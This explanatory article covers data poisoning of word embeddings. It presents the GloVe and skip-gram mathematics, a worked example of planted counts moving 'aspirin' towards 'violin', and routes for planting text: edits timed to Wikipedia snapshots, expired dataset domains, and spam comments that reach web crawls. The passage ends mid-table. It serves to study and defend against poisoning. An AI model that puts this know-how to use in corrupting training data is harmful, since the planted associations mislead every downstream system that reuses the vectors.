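# Data poisoning of word and phrase embeddings: how planted training text makes unrelated concepts neighbours

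## What word and phrase embeddings are, and what poisoning them means

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that stands for a word, a phrase or a longer text. A training program learns the numbers from a large body of text and places related meanings close together, so that other software can compare meanings by arithmetic. Anyone who can add to the text therefore has some influence over the positions. In data poisoning, an attacker plants sentences in the training text, the training program runs as usual, and two unrelated words become neighbours. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, carried out what they believed to be the first data poisoning attack on vectors that other systems reuse.

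### Cosine similarity and neighbour rank

Word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014) are the classic methods for learning word vectors, and both work from which words appear near which others. A vector usually has between 50 and 300 numbers. No one of them means much alone. What carries the meaning is the direction of the whole vector compared with the directions of other vectors, and the usual measure of that is cosine similarity:

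cos(y, z) = (y · z) / (‖y‖ ‖z‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The result ranges from -1 to 1. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 4) point the same way and score 1, while (1, 2) and (2, -1) are at right angles and score 0.

A word's neighbours are ranked by computing the cosine between its vector and that of every other word in the vocabulary, then sorting from highest to lowest. Stanford NLP, the group behind GloVe, lists the nearest neighbours of "frog" as frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard and eleutherodactylus. The Latin words are scientific names for groups of frogs, so "litoria", at rank 3, is a sensible neighbour that few people would think of.

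In a GloVe model that Schuster and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" was among the three words closest to "horrible", with a cosine of 0.8. When they drew 100 pairs of fairly common words at random, the median rank of one word in the other's list was about 192,000, in a vocabulary of 400,000. A rank under ten therefore indicates a strong relation, and a rank in the tens of thousands indicates none. Cosine depends only on the two words, but rank also depends on how many other words are nearby, so the same cosine could mean first place for an isolated word and fiftieth for a word with many near-synonyms. For the same reason, one word can rank high in another's list without the reverse being true.

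Strange neighbours also appear without an attacker. Schuster and colleagues found that ranks shift between training runs, and that very rare words sometimes land close to words they are only loosely related to. A high cosine similarity also doesn't show how two words are related. Stanford NLP points out that "man" and "woman" are similar because both describe human beings, but are opposites in another respect.

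### Why systems reuse vectors from public text

Good word vectors need billions of words of training text. Most teams that want vectors have far less, so they download a finished set. Stanford NLP offers sets trained on Wikipedia, newswire, web pages and Twitter. Its newest Wikipedia and newswire set covers 1.2 million words and was trained on 11.9 billion tokens (words or other units that the program handles as one piece).

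Schuster and colleagues explain that a team can use downloaded vectors as the first layer of its own model, which shortens training. The model can then handle words that never occurred in the team's small labelled dataset, because their vectors lie near those of words that did. Some systems use neighbour lists directly; for example, a search engine may expand a query with the closest words to each query term. One attack on the vectors can therefore affect several systems whose builders never handled the training text.

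Vectors also go out of date. The 2014 GloVe set has no entry for "covid", as Carlson, Bauer and Manning note in *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025). They retrained GloVe on a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia and the Gigaword newswire collection, and trained a second set on 220 billion tokens of web pages, books and Reddit posts. The Wikipedia and newswire set gained over 700,000 words. Such updates are useful, but each one also takes in new text from sites where strangers can write.

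### Static embeddings, contextual embeddings and sentence encoders

GloVe and word2vec produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the weakness of static embeddings with the word "bank". The bank that holds money and the bank of a river share a single vector, which ends up as a blend of both meanings.

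Contextual embeddings avoid blending a word's senses into one vector. A language model such as BERT computes the vector for "bank" from the whole sentence, so the vector depends on whether "withdraw" or "swimmer" appears nearby. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) examined ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found that, on average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Still, the vectors of one word in different sentences resembled each other more than the vectors of two different words did. A false association could therefore persist across many sentences in such a model, but a defender has no single list of neighbours to check for it.

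A sentence encoder turns a whole phrase, sentence or passage into one vector. BERT needs further training to do this well. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that vectors from unmodified BERT did worse on seven similarity tests than a plain average of GloVe vectors, and that further training on sentence pairs fixed this. The trained encoder is also much faster, which explains much of its appeal. To cluster 10,000 sentences, BERT has to process about 50 million pairs, which takes about 65 hours. The encoder processes each sentence once and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which takes about 5 seconds in total.

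Most modern encoders learn which texts to place close together through contrastive training, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the dominant recipe. This training uses pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjusts the encoder so that each text has a higher cosine similarity with its partner than with the other texts in the batch. The pairs therefore determine which texts end up close together. In GloVe, closeness depends instead on counts of how often words appear near each other.

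### Three ways to give a phrase a vector

The oldest of the three methods treats a phrase as if it were one word. Nobody could work out "Air Canada" from "air" and "Canada", as Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues observed in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), one of the founding word2vec papers. They picked out phrases by counting, with a score for each pair of adjacent words:

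score(a, b) = (count(a b) − δ) / (count(a) × count(b))

The score is high when two words often occur together and rarely occur apart. The discount δ excludes pairs of very rare words that appeared together a few times by chance. Pairs that score above a threshold become single tokens, and repeated passes build longer ones, so "New York Times" gets its own vector while "this is" remains two words. Phrases are rarer than words, and rare items have less stable neighbours. In unpoisoned embeddings, the closest entry to "Vasco de Gama" was "Italian explorer" with one variant of the training method and "Lingsugur", a town in India, with another.

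Averaging needs no phrase list. For a phrase of n words the vector is

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

and this works better than one might expect. Mikolov and colleagues found that adding the vectors for "Russia" and "river" gives a result close to "Volga River". But an average has no word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" come out identical. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026), in *StaRSE*, a study of fast sentence vectors for Russian, list the other losses: word senses that depend on context, and meanings that arise only from the combination.

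The remaining method is to run the whole phrase through a sentence encoder. The resulting vector depends on word order, and the encoder can produce a vector for a phrase that never occurred in its training data.

How a phrase gets its vector determines what else changes when that vector is poisoned. A phrase stored as one token can move while its component words stay where they were. Under averaging, if poisoning shifts one word's vector by an amount d, every n-word phrase containing that word shifts by d/n (before any rescaling to unit length), including phrases the attacker never considered. A sentence encoder stores no vector for the phrase, so an attacker has to change how the encoder computes it, and that change may or may not affect similar phrases.

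### Data poisoning and the attacker's two aims

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The victim trains the model with their own code. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that some researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary trains the model and hands it over finished.

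Much of the literature on poisoned language models concerns triggers, which are special words or patterns that cause bad behaviour when they appear in the input. Poisoned word vectors need no trigger, because the poisoning moves the word's own vector to the wrong place. Systems that use the vectors then make errors on ordinary, unaltered input.

Schuster and colleagues describe two aims an attacker might have. Both involve moving a source word s, which may be an existing word or an invented string.

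The first aim is to make s a top neighbour of a target word t. To place s among the r words closest to t, the attacker looks for the smallest addition to the training text that makes cos(s, t) at least as high as the cosine between t and its r-th neighbour. In one of their examples, a job applicant puts a made-up word in a résumé and wants it to be the nearest neighbour of "iOS", so that a search engine that expands queries will bring up that résumé.

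The second aim is to move s from one group of words to another. The attacker names a set POS of words to approach and a set NEG of words to leave, fixes a limit on the amount of added text, and within that limit maximises

J = (sum of cos(s, t) over POS − sum of cos(s, t) over NEG) / (|POS| + |NEG|)

where |POS| and |NEG| are the numbers of words in the two sets. A company's name, for instance, might move away from other company names and towards place names, so that software for recognising names no longer tags it as a company. With a single word in POS and none in NEG, J is just the cosine between source and target.

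Attacks with these two aims leave different traces. A successful attack of the first kind puts an unrelated term in the target's list of neighbours, where someone checking important terms might see it. The surest place to find an attack of the second kind is the source word's own list, but someone has to think to look up that word.

### Two other attacks that data poisoning is confused with

Data poisoning changes the training text but not the training program. An attacker with access to the finished model can instead overwrite vectors directly. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) describes a backdoor that requires changing only one word's vector. In the institute's terminology, this is model poisoning, because the attacker controls the parameters.

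Planting documents in a search index leaves the encoder unchanged. The attacker writes passages whose vectors fall close to those of many queries. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built 50 such passages using one set of general questions and added them to a collection of financial text. At least one of them appeared in the top 20 results for 94.1% of the questions asked of that collection. This is a severe failure of search, but it isn't evidence that poisoned training text can move a word's vector. Zhong and colleagues distinguish their attack from data poisoning because the retriever does not change.

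The confusion comes from the name "corpus poisoning". Zhong and colleagues use it for their attack, and *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) keeps that usage. The full title of *Humpty Dumpty* also contains the phrase, but there the corpus is the training text. Readers have to check which corpus the author means.

Deleting planted passages from a search index ends an attack on the index, and comparing edited vectors with a trusted copy of the file exposes the change. Neither step helps with data poisoning. If the poison was in the text before the publisher trained the vectors, the publisher's own file is poisoned and its checksum will match. Cleaning up the web page afterwards doesn't change copies of the vectors already in use. One planted page may also serve to attack both a search system and the training of word vectors. Zhong and colleagues name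 Wikipedia and Reddit as places where an attacker could insert passages for a search system to find, and Carlson and colleagues trained vectors on text from both.

### Where embeddings are in use in 2026

Malashenko and colleagues list semantic search, clustering, duplicate removal, recommendation and retrieval-augmented generation as uses of embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers using documents fetched by a search step, which typically ranks them by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes this principle as central to the field. The most accurate embedding models for this work are contextual.

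Static vectors are still used where speed or memory is limited. The StaRSE model of Malashenko and colleagues processes a sentence in 0.08 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while the contextual encoder closest to it in quality takes 1.43 milliseconds and scores 2.6 points higher on a 100-point Russian benchmark. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) describes a real-time service that runs on a static table of about 30,000 tokens. *Accelerating FastDEC Clustering Algorithm with GPUs* (2026) uses the 2024 GloVe vectors, though only as test data for a clustering program.

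Static embeddings are now made in two different ways, and the 2020 results cover only one of them. GloVe and word2vec build vectors from words that occur near each other in text, and Schuster and colleagues attacked that process. They left contextual embeddings aside, partly because static ones were faster to train and easier to store. Many of the newer static tables start from a contextual model instead. The table in *SwiftEmbed* is distilled from a sentence encoder, and Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, extract word vectors from a trained encoder and then refine them. StaRSE starts with the input vectors of a Russian BERT model, then applies contrastive training on adjacent sentences from documents. Public text still shapes all of these vectors, but through pairs of passages and the training of a large model, and the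 2020 experiments did not measure how far planted text would move a word that way.

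## How counts of words appearing together decide which words are neighbours

GloVe first reduces the training text to a table of co-occurrence counts. Each row stands for a word, and each column for a word that might appear near it. Each cell records how often the two words appeared within a few words of each other, with closer appearances counting for more. GloVe then learns its vectors from the table alone. Word2vec's skip-gram model makes passes over the text instead of building a table, but its vectors depend on the same kind of counts. An attacker therefore has to change these counts to move a word's vector in either model.

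Changing them is easy, because the table is a sum. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, a study of how stereotypes enter GloVe vectors, write the table X for a collection of n documents as

X = X⁽¹⁾ + X⁽²⁾ + … + X⁽ⁿ⁾

where each term is the table for one document. A planted document adds its counts to the total like any other, and afterwards nothing in the table shows which counts came from which document.

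### GloVe's objective, term by term

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) starts from ratios of counts. It compares the words that appear near "ice" with those that appear near "steam" in a corpus of 6 billion tokens. "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. "Water", which is related to both, had a ratio of 1.36, and "fashion", which is related to neither, had 0.96. The ratio is therefore far from 1 only for words related to one of the two but not the other.

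They then looked for vectors whose arithmetic reproduces these ratios. Each word gets two vectors: a word vector w for its role as a row of the table, and a context vector w̃ for its role as a column. Pennington and colleagues required that the dot product (the top of the fraction in the cosine formula) of a context vector with the difference between two word vectors give the logarithm of the ratio:

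(w_ice − w_steam) · w̃_solid = ln 8.9 ≈ 2.2

For "fashion" the same calculation should give roughly 0. A few steps of algebra turn this requirement into a condition on single pairs of words, w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j = ln X_ij. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can't satisfy it for every pair at once, so GloVe looks for the vectors that minimise the total squared error:

J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − ln X_ij)²

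The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j in the vocabulary.

X_ij counts how often words i and j appear near each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. Each time the two words appear d places apart, the count rises by 1/d, so adjacent words add 1. Pairs farther apart than a limit called the window add nothing. Schuster and colleagues used a window of 10 words when they trained GloVe on all of Wikipedia.

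The bias terms b_i and b̃_j are single numbers that account for how common each word is, so the dot product only has to capture how far a pair's count departs from what the two words' overall frequencies would produce. Without the bias terms, the dot product would have to be large for almost every pair that includes a word such as "the".

The logarithm compresses the counts, which can span eight or nine orders of magnitude in a corpus of reasonable size. A rise from 1 to 10 changes the target value as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. This is the formula's most important feature for judging the risk of poisoning, because the first few planted co-occurrences raise the target value far more than later ones do.

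The function f decides how much each pair matters:

f(x) = (x/100)^(3/4) if x is below 100, and 1 otherwise

A pair with a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, a pair with a count of 10 gets 0.18, and any pair with a count of 100 or more gets the full weight of 1. Pennington and colleagues chose the power 3/4 because it worked slightly better than a linear weighting, and found that the choice of cutoff made little difference. Pairs that never co-occur, which make up 75% to 95% of the table, have a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. The weighting gives an established word some protection, because its many frequent pairs outweigh a handful of planted ones. A rare word has less protection because it has few or no frequent pairs.

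The formula also shows how an attacker can move one word while barely disturbing the rest of the vocabulary. Brunet and colleagues point out that the error for a word's row involves that word's vector and no other word vector. The context vectors and bias terms appear in every row, so a change could in principle spread through them. However, Brunet and colleagues treated both as fixed when they estimated the effect of removing a document, and their estimates were still very accurate.

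### What the skip-gram model factorises

Skip-gram learns by telling real pairs from random ones. For each word w and nearby context word c in the text, the program also draws k context words at random, known as negative samples. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

ln σ(w · c) + k · E[ln σ(−w · c_N)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability, c_N is a random context word and E denotes an average over the random draws. The first part grows when the dot product is large for the real pair. The second grows when the dot products for random pairs are small. Distance matters here too. With a window of 5, the program always uses a word next to w, but uses a word five places away only one time in five.

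A pair that occurs often in the text gets many pushes upward. If both words are common, the pair also turns up often among the random draws and gets many pushes downward. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where the pushes balance. They gathered all the terms that involve one pair:

#(w, c) · ln σ(w · c) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / |D|) · ln σ(−w · c)

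Here #(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each word, and |D| is the total number of pairs. Setting the derivative to zero and solving gives

w · c = ln( #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − ln k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of how many times more often they appear together than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 involve the word w and 2,000 involve the context c. By chance, w and c would appear together in 2 pairs. If they appear together in 20, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is ln 10, about 2.3. With k = 5, the pushes balance at a dot product of about 0.7.

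Levy and Goldberg describe this as implicit matrix factorisation. Factorising a matrix means writing it as the product of smaller ones, and skip-gram approximates the full table of PMI values (each reduced by ln k) by multiplying a table of word vectors by a table of context vectors. Their Wikipedia experiment had 189,533 words and as many contexts, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. With vectors of 500 numbers, the two smaller tables have about 190 million cells in total.

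The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions for each dot product to take its best value independently of the others, which in practice they don't. With k = 1, the objective was 31% off its best possible value for vectors of 100 numbers and 7% off for vectors of 1,000. When the dot products can't all take their best values, training fits frequent pairs more closely than infrequent ones, much as it does with GloVe's weighting.

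PMI suggests why it takes more poison to move a more frequent word. In the example above, w occurred in 1,000 pairs, and 20 joint appearances were ten times the number expected by chance. If w occurred in 100,000 pairs, chance would produce 200 joint appearances, and reaching the same ratio would take 2,000.

### Which patterns survive the compression

The 2014 result left a gap. Many different sets of short vectors approximate the PMI table to some degree, and Levy and Goldberg's equation doesn't determine which of them training will find. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a simplified version of skip-gram that they could solve exactly. The table it approximates is

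M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

where P_ij is the share of pairs made up of words i and j, and P_i P_j is the share that chance would produce. An entry is 0 when the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. If the vectors have d numbers, training keeps the d strongest patterns in this table (its top eigenvectors) and learns them one at a time, strongest first. On Wikipedia the three strongest corresponded to biography, government and geography.

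Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Ordinary word2vec completed 68.0% of a standard set of analogies correctly. Vectors computed directly from M* completed 66.3%, while those computed directly from the PMI table completed 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative entries set to zero. M* is therefore a much better guide than the PMI table to what word2vec learns. However, the theory assumes that a word's two vectors are identical and that word pairs have a particular weighting, and they did not compare their results with GloVe.

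None of this work involved planted text, but it likely has two consequences for poisoning. One is that repeating a single pair of words soon has little further effect. A pair that appears together ten times as often as chance predicts has an M* entry of 1.64, and at a hundred times the entry is only 1.96. PMI would double over the same range, from 2.3 to 4.6.

A planted link between two words is also more likely to survive the compression if it shows up in many cells of the table, because the source word now appears near dozens of the words that usually surround the target. A link that shows up in only one cell is a weak pattern, and the compression will probably discard it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) notes that each increase in the number of dimensions brings in finer patterns, so longer vectors should have more room for a narrow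 planted link.

### First-order and second-order proximity

Two words can end up close for two reasons. First-order proximity comes from appearing together, as "polar" and "bear" do. Such words are related but don't necessarily mean similar things. Second-order proximity comes from appearing with the same other words, even if the two never appear together.

Two words can have close embeddings even if they rarely appear together. Writers seldom put "horrible" and "terrible" side by side, because they mean the same and sound alike, so using both would seem redundant. When Schuster and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by PMI with "horrible", "terrible" came 3,675th, yet it was among the three words closest to "horrible" in their GloVe model. That closeness comes mostly from sentences that use only one of the words, to describe weather, accidents or films that the other could describe equally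 well.

In GloVe, a word's row of counts determines its part of the total error, so two words with identical rows end up with very close vectors, even if their count with each other is zero.

GloVe and word2vec differ in how much weight they give to each kind of proximity. GloVe publishes the sum of a word's two vectors, e = w + w̃. For words u and v the dot product then expands to

e_u · e_v = (w_u · w̃_v + w̃_u · w_v) + (w_u · w_v + w̃_u · w̃_v)

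The first bracket contains dot products of word vectors with context vectors. Training fits these products to the counts of u and v appearing together, so the bracket reflects first-order proximity. The second bracket compares word vectors with word vectors and context vectors with context vectors. It is conjectured to reflect second-order proximity, the degree to which u and v share contexts, and this conjecture has good experimental support. Word2vec discards its context vectors, which leaves only w_u · w_v. Planted sentences that merely put two words together should therefore work better against GloVe than against word2vec.

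Levy and Goldberg wrote in 2014 that they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar vectors to words with similar contexts. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of text in which each document mixes several topics. In this model, any embedding that reproduces a certain table of co-occurrence ratios gives similar vectors to words with similar ties to the topics. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) also uses such ratios to explain why adding and subtracting word vectors can complete analogies.

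An experiment on the names of months shows that second-order proximity can be robust. In many embeddings the twelve months form a circle, with each month next to the ones before and after it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, removed every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle remained in vectors of moderate length. They explain that many other words vary with the time of year, so each month's counts with those words are enough to place it. Similarly, if planted text has given two words many shared companions, deleting every sentence that contains both may not separate them.

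### Estimating closeness from counts alone

An attacker can't retrain an embedding after every candidate sentence, so Schuster and colleagues needed a formula that predicts how close two words will be from counts of words appearing together. A defender can use the same formula to check whether the text accounts for a suspicious pair of neighbours.

They start from a matrix M with entries of the form

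M_uv = max( ln C_uv − B_u − B_v, 0 )

where C_uv is the co-occurrence count and the B terms reduce the influence of common words. For skip-gram, the B terms come from the PMI formula. For GloVe they are the bias terms, which GloVe learns in training but which anyone can approximate closely from existing vectors. The maximum with 0 means that counts too low to be notable have no effect.

The first-order estimate is the entry M_uv, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The second-order estimate is the cosine between the two words' rows of M, which is high when both rows have large entries for the same contexts. The combined estimate is the average of the two.

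To test the estimates, they trained GloVe and skip-gram on all of Wikipedia and drew 500 source words and 500 target words from the 50,000 most common. They then compared the estimates with the cosine similarities of the trained embeddings for all 250,000 pairs. The correlations below use, for each method, the matrix that it approximately factorises.

| Estimate | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
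| First-order (appearing together) | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Second-order (shared contexts) | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Average of the two | 0.56 | 0.36 |

These results fit the algebra. The combined estimate works best for GloVe, which keeps both kinds of vector. For skip-gram, which keeps only word vectors, the second-order estimate is clearly the best, and adding the first-order estimate makes it worse. Using the skip-gram matrix for GloVe also lowers its best correlation to 0.36.

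### Why correlation does not establish control

A correlation of 0.56 is respectable, but it describes word pairs in ordinary text and may not hold for the unusual pairs an attacker creates.

In normal writing, words that appear together also tend to share other companions. "Violin" and "bow" occur in the same sentences, and both occur near "string" and "concert". The first-order estimate for skip-gram could therefore correlate with trained similarity even if that similarity came entirely from shared companions. An attacker can add joint appearances without adding shared companions, and the correlation would then be a poor predictor of the result. This appears to be roughly what happens, since the 2020 attacks on skip-gram were far weaker when they relied on joint appearances alone.

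The estimates also scatter widely. If these are ordinary linear correlations, a value of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in trained similarity, and 0.47 for about 22%. An estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong about the one pair an attacker usually cares about. Earlier researchers had derived formulas that link dot products to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count, and some defended them with correlation tests. Those formulas leave out second-order proximity, so they would put "horrible" and "terrible" far apart.

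The only way to establish whether the counts control the vectors is to change the counts, retrain, and measure how the vectors change. Schuster and colleagues did this for 100 pairs of words. In the retrained GloVe vectors, cosine similarity rose roughly in line with the increase in the combined estimate. This is much better evidence for control than the 250,000 correlations, although it covers far fewer pairs.

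### A worked example: moving "aspirin" towards "violin"

A table with five context words and invented counts shows how planted counts affect second-order proximity. It is small enough to check by hand.

| | bow | string | concert | tablet | dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| aspirin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

If we take the natural logarithm of each count and leave out the bias terms, the row for "violin" becomes (4.6, 4.6, 4.6, 0, 0) and the row for "aspirin" becomes (0, 0, 0, 3.0, 3.0). The zeros are counts of 1, since ln 1 = 0. No column has a positive number in both rows, so their cosine is 0.

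Now suppose that planted text adds 20 to each of the first three counts for "aspirin". Each count becomes 21, and ln 21 is about 3.0, so the row for "aspirin" is close to (3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0). Its cosine with "violin" rises to about 0.78, even though "aspirin" has kept all its medical contexts and the planted text never mentions "violin".

If a is the logarithm of each of the three musical counts and b the logarithm of each of the two medical ones, the cosine is

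cos = √3 · a / √(3a² + 2b²)

so it depends only on the ratio of a to b. The next table gives the result for the rare "aspirin" above and for a common one whose counts with "tablet" and "dose" are 2,000 each.

| Added to each musical count | Cosine, rare "aspirin" | Cosine, common "aspirin" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

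Rare words are easier to move than common ones. Twenty additions per context take the rare word to 0.78, while the common word needs about 2,260 per context to reach the same value. GloVe's weighting would widen the gap, because it gives the rare word's planted counts of 21 and genuine counts of 20 a weight of about 0.3 each, whereas the common word's planted counts still get about 0.3 and its genuine counts get 1. A newly coined drug or product name is therefore much more exposed than an established word, because it has hardly any genuine counts to outweigh the planted ones.

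Additions also have diminishing returns. For the rare word, the first 5 additions per context contribute 0.59, the next 15 contribute 0.19, and the 180 after that contribute 0.13. Schuster and colleagues found the same pattern in real counts. While computing changes for their 100 word pairs, they recorded at each step how much every possible further addition would raise the estimated closeness. Over the first 10,000 steps, nearly all of these gains shrank or stayed level from one step to the next. Planted counts usually start where each addition has the most effect, because unrelated words have seldom appeared together. Among 50,000 common words in Wikipedia, only about 1% of a word's possible co-occurrences had a count above zero.

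The example leaves out several things that affect a real attack, including bias terms and neighbour rank. The second-order estimate correlates with GloVe similarity at 0.43 when it uses plain logarithms of counts, as here, and at 0.53 when it includes the bias terms. The bias terms also create a threshold, so planted co-occurrences with a given context may have no effect until the count exceeds it. In a full vocabulary, "violin" already has "cello" and "viola" close by, and a cosine of 0.78 might not be enough to displace them. Because returns diminish, an attacker may need few planted co-occurrences to bring a rare word into the right region but many more to rank it above the closest genuine neighbours.

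## Who can change the training text, and how much of it survives to training

Planted sentences change the counts only if they are in the text when the training program reads it. To judge whether an embedding could be poisoned, an investigator first lists every source of its training text, then finds out who can write to each one, how long changes there stay up, and when the training team (or whoever supplied the text) took its copy.

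A false sentence added to Wikipedia influences the vectors if it is still there when its article is copied for training. The 2024 GloVe vectors, for example, were trained partly on a July 2024 copy of Wikipedia, so they were influenced by any false sentence that an editor removed ten minutes after its article was copied, but not by one added that August, however long it stayed up.

### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

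Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, called dumps or snapshots. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a snapshot could permanently preserve a short-lived edit. At the time, Wikipedia began copying its English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, and each copy took nearly a day. It copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied.

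Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of edit history to measure how quickly editors undo bad edits, without making any edits themselves. Editors undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these times and the accuracy of the predictions, they estimated that an attacker could have got a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. Rate limits and account blocks would probably keep a real attacker well below that. But the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker who wants to move a single rare word may need only a few articles.

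Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median share of articles that could be poisoned was 8.2%, and the maximum was 25.3%. Smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Training sets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

These reversion times cover only edits that somebody noticed and undid. Editors may never remove a sentence that is well written and contains nothing obviously false, so an attacker who writes one doesn't need to time the edit. Carlini and colleagues concede that their defences depend on someone recognising the edit as malicious. This dependence matters more for embeddings than for most targets, because a sentence can place a word near unrelated words without making a false claim.

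### Expired web domains

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different content to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets, mostly images with captions, and found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in either of the large datasets LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

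To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each list, served no content, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already made such an attack and found none.

One of their experiments produced planted neighbours, although between images and words. They replaced 1,000 of about 400 million images for each target, then trained a model that gives images and captions vectors in the same space. For 60% of the targets, the chosen image ended up closer to an unrelated label than to any other label in the test.

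Changes made to a page after it was listed can affect a team training word vectors only if the team downloads pages afresh from somebody else's list. A stored crawl contains the text itself, so later changes to the pages don't affect it, though it may already contain poisoned text.

### What changed after 2023

Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, which are fingerprints computed from the exact contents of a file. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. Checking the hashes stops the attack completely but discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the images. Three large datasets came out after the paper without any hashes.

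For Wikipedia, they proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' reversions before release. They estimated that waiting a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

In January 2026 Wikimedia dropped its mid-month snapshot and introduced a new export, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a public task log. In the log, Wikimedia recommends the new files because they are more stable, with no mention of poisoning. The new export is built from a stored table of page revisions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), so the 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to it. However,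 Wikimedia had no plans to stop using the old process to make the widely used file of current articles. A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer chances, but the starting date is still public.

A team can avoid the timing problem by using the export of full revision history and choosing, for each article, a version that stood for several days before anyone replaced it. This gives much the same protection as a holding period, except on pages that nobody watches.

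### Comments as a route into web crawls

Most web text in large training sets comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Getting a crawler to visit a page is easy. *Feeding the crawlers* (2026), a presentation to the IETF, the internet standards body, describes a website for a made-up company that served a billion requests in five months. Five bots made more than three quarters of them. However, a visited page may never reach a training set.

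Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied what happens after the visit. Their attacker owns no websites and posts comments under other people's articles, using the sort of software that already spreads spam. The attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will collect, so the question is what fraction of attempts will get through. They call their method for estimating it HALFLIFE:

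P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The text is captured if it remains after software converts the page to plain text, and not filtered if the page then passes the training team's quality checks.

For the first step, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl for signs of a comment system. For the other steps, they replaced real comments in stored pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set for language models. The last column below is the product of the results from each step.

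| Step | Share that passes | Share of crawled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
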